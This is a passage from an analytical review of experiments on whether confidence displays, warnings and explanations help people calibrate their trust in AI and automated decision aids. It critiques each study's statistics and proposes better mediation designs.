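Zhang and colleagues think participants had too little to contribute when the AI was unsure. Working alone, participants were right in about 65% of cases and the AI in about 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. When the AI was very confident, people usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers.

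The experiment would probably also have missed a small benefit. By the formula *a* + *s*(*r* − *a*), relying on the AI 20 percentage points more often adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of accuracy. With 36 people per group and 40 trials each, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 1.6 points.

In a follow-up, nine new participants saw how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. The researchers hoped participants would recognize doubtful predictions because no fact would stand out. But participants relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels, and their accuracy didn't improve. Nine people are too few to show that such explanations never work.

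In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten practice photographs, participants answered questions about their trust, then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

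In the first experiment, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% with the overconfident one recognised that it was miscalibrated. In the second, the researchers told participants whether their AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem.

This help didn't make them significantly more accurate. People who were warned about the overconfident AI adopted its advice 46% of the time, compared with 70% for those who weren't warned. Misuse fell by about 10 percentage points, but disuse rose by 7. The AI's advice improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 without the warning.

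The warning also lowered people's trust in the AI's predictions, although these were as accurate as before. In the second experiment, people with either miscalibrated AI trusted its predictions less than people with the well-calibrated one did, even though all three AIs were right 70% of the time. They had learned that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated and concluded, on doubtful grounds, that its predictions were also less accurate.

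The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would expect it to be right 60% of the time, less often than the 65% people averaged alone. But the example of underconfidence also exaggerated the gap, and people didn't adopt the underconfident AI's advice significantly more often, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

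The warning's effects are also less certain than if they had come from a randomised comparison. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people within each experiment, but had to estimate the warning's effects by comparing two separately run experiments.

### When performance improved

Pilots seem to have benefited from case-by-case information about an aid's confidence. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates on its confidence.

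Both calibration and performance were better among the pilots with updated information. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

Some pilots seem to have turned the information into a simple rule, though. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that a common strategy was to always disagree with low-confidence advice, which would lead a pilot to reject it even when it was right.

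Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried intervening only when people seemed to rely on an aid too much. Participants flew a simulated drone over roads to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between inspecting an image themselves and using automatic inspection, which was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% after a thunderstorm began.

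People in most groups received a cue if they kept choosing automatic inspection during the storm. The cue was a warning sign, a sound, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A control group received no cue. All groups could see an indicator of the aid's current reliability.

The written message worked best. People who received it personally inspected 63% of the later checkpoints in the storm, compared with 22% in the control group. They also distinguished damaged from undamaged roads better, with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 0.92 versus 0.38. Their accuracy was 72% versus 60%, but the differences in accuracy among the five groups weren't significant.

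The evidence is weaker than these differences suggest. The analysis covered six checkpoints per person in the storm, of which only about two would have had potholes, so individual sensitivity scores were very rough. After random assignment, Okamura and Yamada also excluded 78 of the 194 participants (40%) because they flew off course and didn't inspect enough checkpoints in time, which can make the remaining groups less comparable.

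A system can also help by estimating when its user is likely to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, returned to the income-prediction task. They collected some of each person's predictions, inferred the rules that person seemed to use, and let the person correct those rules. They then estimated how likely the person was to be right about a new case by applying the rules to similar cases with known answers.

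In an experiment with 293 people, some participants saw this estimate beside the AI's chance of being right. For others, the system used the comparison to adapt how it gave advice. All three versions led to more appropriate trust than the baselines, particularly when the AI was wrong, and the teams performed better. Most measures of participants' perceptions or experience of the process did not differ significantly.

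The largest reported gain comes from *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw advice with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 20% when the confidence was well calibrated and by 2% when it was miscalibrated.

These figures are in percentage points. Someone who solves 26% of the puzzles working alone, about the average in a pilot study, would reach 46% after a gain of 20 points. A relative gain of 20% would take her only to 31%.

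But Fregosi and colleagues classified each piece of advice separately. They called it calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Suppose an aid is right nine times in ten when highly confident. Its "high confidence" label may be perfectly accurate, but this method would count nine of those answers as calibrated and the tenth as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compared cases where the label correctly suggested whether the advice was right with cases where it was misleading, rather than comparing a calibrated aid with a miscalibrated one.

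The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order. The number of right recommendations in each set matters too, because someone who gets 26% right alone can gain up to 74 percentage points on puzzles with right advice, while wrong advice can hardly help her. The experiment does show that people respond strongly to an aid's confidence, since they often rejected right advice that came with low confidence. But it tested the effect of confidence labels and was not designed to improve the calibration of anyone's trust.

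### Showing the aid's reasoning or its limitations

Tatasciore and colleagues tested two kinds of information together. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, weighing factors such as travel time and fuel. An aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. Every student completed half the missions with only basic information about the aid's priorities, and half with a display of how it had calculated each vehicle's scores. Half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and were told that these meant 90% and 60% confidence.

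Showing the calculations helped. Students accepted about 91% of right recommendations instead of 86%, but rejected wrong ones about as often as before, 73% of the time compared with 72%. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, their overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because they accepted more of it. (Displaying a model's workings made people worse at correcting its large mistakes in the apartment-price experiments, so this benefit isn't guaranteed.)

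Students also trusted the aid more when they could see its calculations, rating their trust an average of 2.60 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.41 when they could not. The aid was equally reliable in both conditions. Without a way to convert the ratings into percentages, we cannot tell whether the increase brought students' trust closer to the aid's reliability.

The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy or trust, although students did use them. When recommendations were labeled somewhat confident rather than highly confident, students rejected more of the wrong ones (74% compared with 64%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (87% compared with 91%).

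*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining an AI's limitations helps people without medical training calibrate their trust in it. The researchers showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before starting, one group learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotation or blurring, could greatly change the AI's prediction. The other groups received less information or examples without this warning.

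After each assessment, participants rated their trust in it and estimated its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues compared these answers with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about the limitations and the group with the least information differed in calibration in about half of the trust comparisons and two-thirds of the estimated accuracy comparisons. A general trust questionnaire showed no such difference once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as participants' general tendency to trust.

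Which 15 lesions people saw explained about 31% of the variance in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance. Most of this probably reflects differences in the AI's performance, because the set of lesions explained only about 6% of the variance in the trust ratings themselves. Calibration could vary between sets even if nobody noticed how good the predictions were. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it was 90% accurate. Ventura and colleagues instead take the 31% as a sign that people did notice.

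Participants made no diagnoses and didn't decide whether to follow the AI, so the study can't show whether learning about the AI's limitations would help anyone make better decisions.

| Study | Task and sample | Intervention | Effect on calibration or trust | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Predicting income; 72 crowdworkers | AI's confidence in each case | Reliance followed confidence more closely | No significant change in accuracy |
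| Li and colleagues | Identifying cities; 252 people in two experiments | Warning about miscalibrated confidence, with feedback | More people recognised the problem (26–29% before, 74–76% after); trust fell | No significant change in accuracy |
| McGuirl and Sarter | Flying in icy conditions; 30 instructor pilots | Updated information about the aid's confidence | More precise estimates of accuracy | Fewer stalls |
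| Okamura and Yamada | Finding potholes; 116 people analysed | Cues during apparent over-reliance | More manual inspection in the storm (63% with the written message, 22% without cues) | Higher *d*′ with the written message; no significant difference in accuracy |
| Ma and colleagues | Predicting income; 293 people | Comparison of the person's and the AI's chances of being right | More appropriate trust | Better team performance |
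| Fregosi and colleagues | Logic puzzles; 184 people | Confidence that matched or contradicted the correctness of the advice | No trust rating; appropriate reliance 0.47 with matching confidence, 0.25 with contradictory confidence | Accuracy up 20 or 2 percentage points |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, calculations | Choosing vehicles; 131 students | Display of the aid's calculations | Higher trust; no calibration score | Higher *d*′, mostly from accepting right advice |
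| Tatasciore and colleagues, confidence | Same students | "Highly" or "somewhat" confident labels | Reliance followed confidence; no overall change in trust | No significant change |
| Ventura and colleagues | Assessing an AI's judgements of skin lesions; 418 people | Explanation of the AI's limitations | Some differences case by case, none on the general scale | No measure |

### Why did some interventions work?

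An extension of the formula for final accuracy helps to compare these results. Suppose cases fall into several kinds, such as those where the aid is confident and those where it isn't. If an intervention changes how often a person relies on the aid for each kind, her accuracy changes by

Σ *w*ₖ × Δ*s*ₖ × (*r*ₖ − *a*ₖ).

Here *w*ₖ is the share of cases of kind *k*, Δ*s*ₖ is the change in how often she relies on the aid, *r*ₖ is the aid's accuracy, and *a*ₖ is her own. The formula assumes she can't tell right advice from wrong among cases of the same kind.

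Suppose a baggage-screening aid is right about 95% of tidy bags and 55% of cluttered ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A screener working alone is right about 80% of tidy bags and 75% of cluttered ones. If she relies on the aid for half of each kind, she gets 76.25% of bags right overall. Relying on it only for tidy bags would raise that to 85%. But if she were right about only 50% of cluttered bags on her own, she would do best to follow the aid on every bag, and knowing that it was less accurate on cluttered ones wouldn't improve her score.

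The successful interventions may have worked because they told people *which* cases were doubtful, not just how reliable the aid was overall. This fits the results for the pilots who received updated information and for the people whom Li and colleagues warned only about the AI's confidence in general. But the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Tatasciore and colleagues also provided case-by-case information, and accuracy didn't significantly improve.

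Information about an aid's reliability doesn't always change people's behaviour, either. The control group in the drone experiment could see that the aid's reliability had dropped, but they barely increased the number of checkpoints they inspected themselves. A message shown just after a questionable choice had more effect than an indicator that was always on the screen.

Another explanation is that people benefit when they know something the aid doesn't. Pilots can feel how an aircraft responds, and people can recognise a pothole in an image when an automatic system fails to. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by withholding marital status from the AI for half of their participants, who knew they had this extra fact. Having the extra fact made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In a separate test, however, the AI was 83% accurate without the fact and 84% accurate with it,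 so the participants' advantage was very small.

It matters more whether people have a better option when they reject the advice. In the drone experiment they did, because manual inspection was about 86% accurate during the storm and the aid was 50% accurate. Based on the share of checkpoints that people inspected themselves, expected accuracy was 58% in the control group and 73% in the group with the written message, close to the actual 60% and 72%. The increase in manual inspection is therefore enough to explain the improvement, without any other benefit from the message.

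In the income-prediction task, people had no better option when the AI was unsure, because they were still less accurate than it was. In the city task, the AI's average advantage over an unaided person was only about five points, so following it somewhat more or less often couldn't change the results much unless people also got better at choosing when to follow it. The method Ma and colleagues tested addresses this problem by comparing the AI's chance of being right with the person's, instead of treating low confidence as a reason to reject the AI.

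The vehicle experiment looks like a counterexample because the students' own judgement was much better than advice that was 60% likely to be right. In training, they were right about 83% of the time without the aid. But they seem to have been relying on their own judgement already, since they were right about 82% of the time when the aid was somewhat confident and 88% when it was highly confident.

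According to signal detection theory, the confidence labels could have added little to accuracy. Suppose a student is 83% accurate alone, makes errors unrelated to the aid's, and sets her criterion optimally. She would be about 86.5% accurate if she knew only that the aid was 75% reliable, and 88% accurate if she also used the labels perfectly. An experiment with about 65 people per group, who differed considerably in skill, could easily miss a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

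The best explanation therefore seems to be that an intervention helps when users have a better option and are not already taking it. Case-by-case information helps them recognize when they have a better option, and one reason they may have one is that they have information the aid lacks. But these experiments also differed in many other ways, including users' expertise and display design. A proper test would independently vary whether people see which cases are doubtful and whether they are better or worse than the aid at those cases.

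### Was calibrated trust the cause?

An intervention can improve performance by supplying useful information, whether or not it changes trust. Suppose an airport adds a yellow light that comes on when the screening aid is unsure, and tells its screeners to open every bag that triggers it. They will probably find more weapons. They may also learn how often the aid is wrong and estimate its reliability more accurately. If so, they would show better calibration and better performance than screeners at an airport without the light, although they opened the bags because of the rule.

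The same explanation could apply to the pilots. The updated display may have improved their estimates of the aid's accuracy and, separately, shown them when to ignore its advice. A pilot who always rejected low-confidence advice could have avoided some stalls without changing her general trust in the aid.

In the drone experiment, Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from behaviour rather than asking participants about it. They treated the choice of automatic inspection as evidence that people trusted the aid more than themselves. But automatic inspection was also faster, and a person may obey a message that criticises her choice without reconsidering how good the aid is.

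Li and colleagues found evidence that trust and accuracy can change separately. In their first experiment, the AI's advice improved accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was well calibrated, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly among the three groups. A comparison of the two experiments shows that a warning lowered trust in the miscalibrated AIs without significantly changing accuracy.

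### What a mediation test would need

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Li and colleagues used it to explain why an overconfident AI helped people 4.7 points less than a well-calibrated one. Increased misuse accounted for a loss of 6.2 points, and more frequent adoption of advice accounted for a gain of 2.9. The remaining 1.3-point loss wasn't statistically significant, and they concluded that these two behaviours fully mediated the effect.

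This doesn't show whether trust was responsible, because misuse and adoption are behaviours. The researchers also calculated them from the same answers as accuracy, so we would expect them to account for most of the difference.

To test whether calibrated trust is the mediator, researchers would have to measure trust as an attitude, or at least perceived reliability, separately from what people do with the advice. They would need to do this after the intervention but before the trials on which they score performance. Otherwise, the analysis could reverse cause and effect. The aid's reliability should also vary enough for some people to trust it too much and others too little, so that better calibration doesn't just mean more trust.

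Even then, random assignment would show only that the intervention changed calibration, not that calibration changed performance, because people wouldn't have been randomly assigned a level of calibration. If attentiveness had a correlation of 0.4 with both calibration and performance, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between them, even if calibration had no effect on performance.

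A stronger design would vary trust and case-by-case information separately. Some participants could get an accurate summary of the aid's record, others could get marks on doubtful cases, and the rest could get both or neither. If calibrated trust improves performance by itself, the summary should help even without the marks. If the marks help just as much when participants already estimate the aid's reliability accurately, their benefit probably doesn't come from correcting that estimate.

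Testing this directly would take a large experiment. Suppose an intervention improves calibration by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of calibration improves performance by 0.2 standard deviations, about as strong as the link Merritt and colleagues found between calibration and failure detection. Performance would then improve by only 0.1 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Zhang and colleagues had 36 people with confidence scores and 36 without, and Li and colleagues had 42 in each group. Their results count against a large benefit from calibration, but they would almost certainly have missed one this small.
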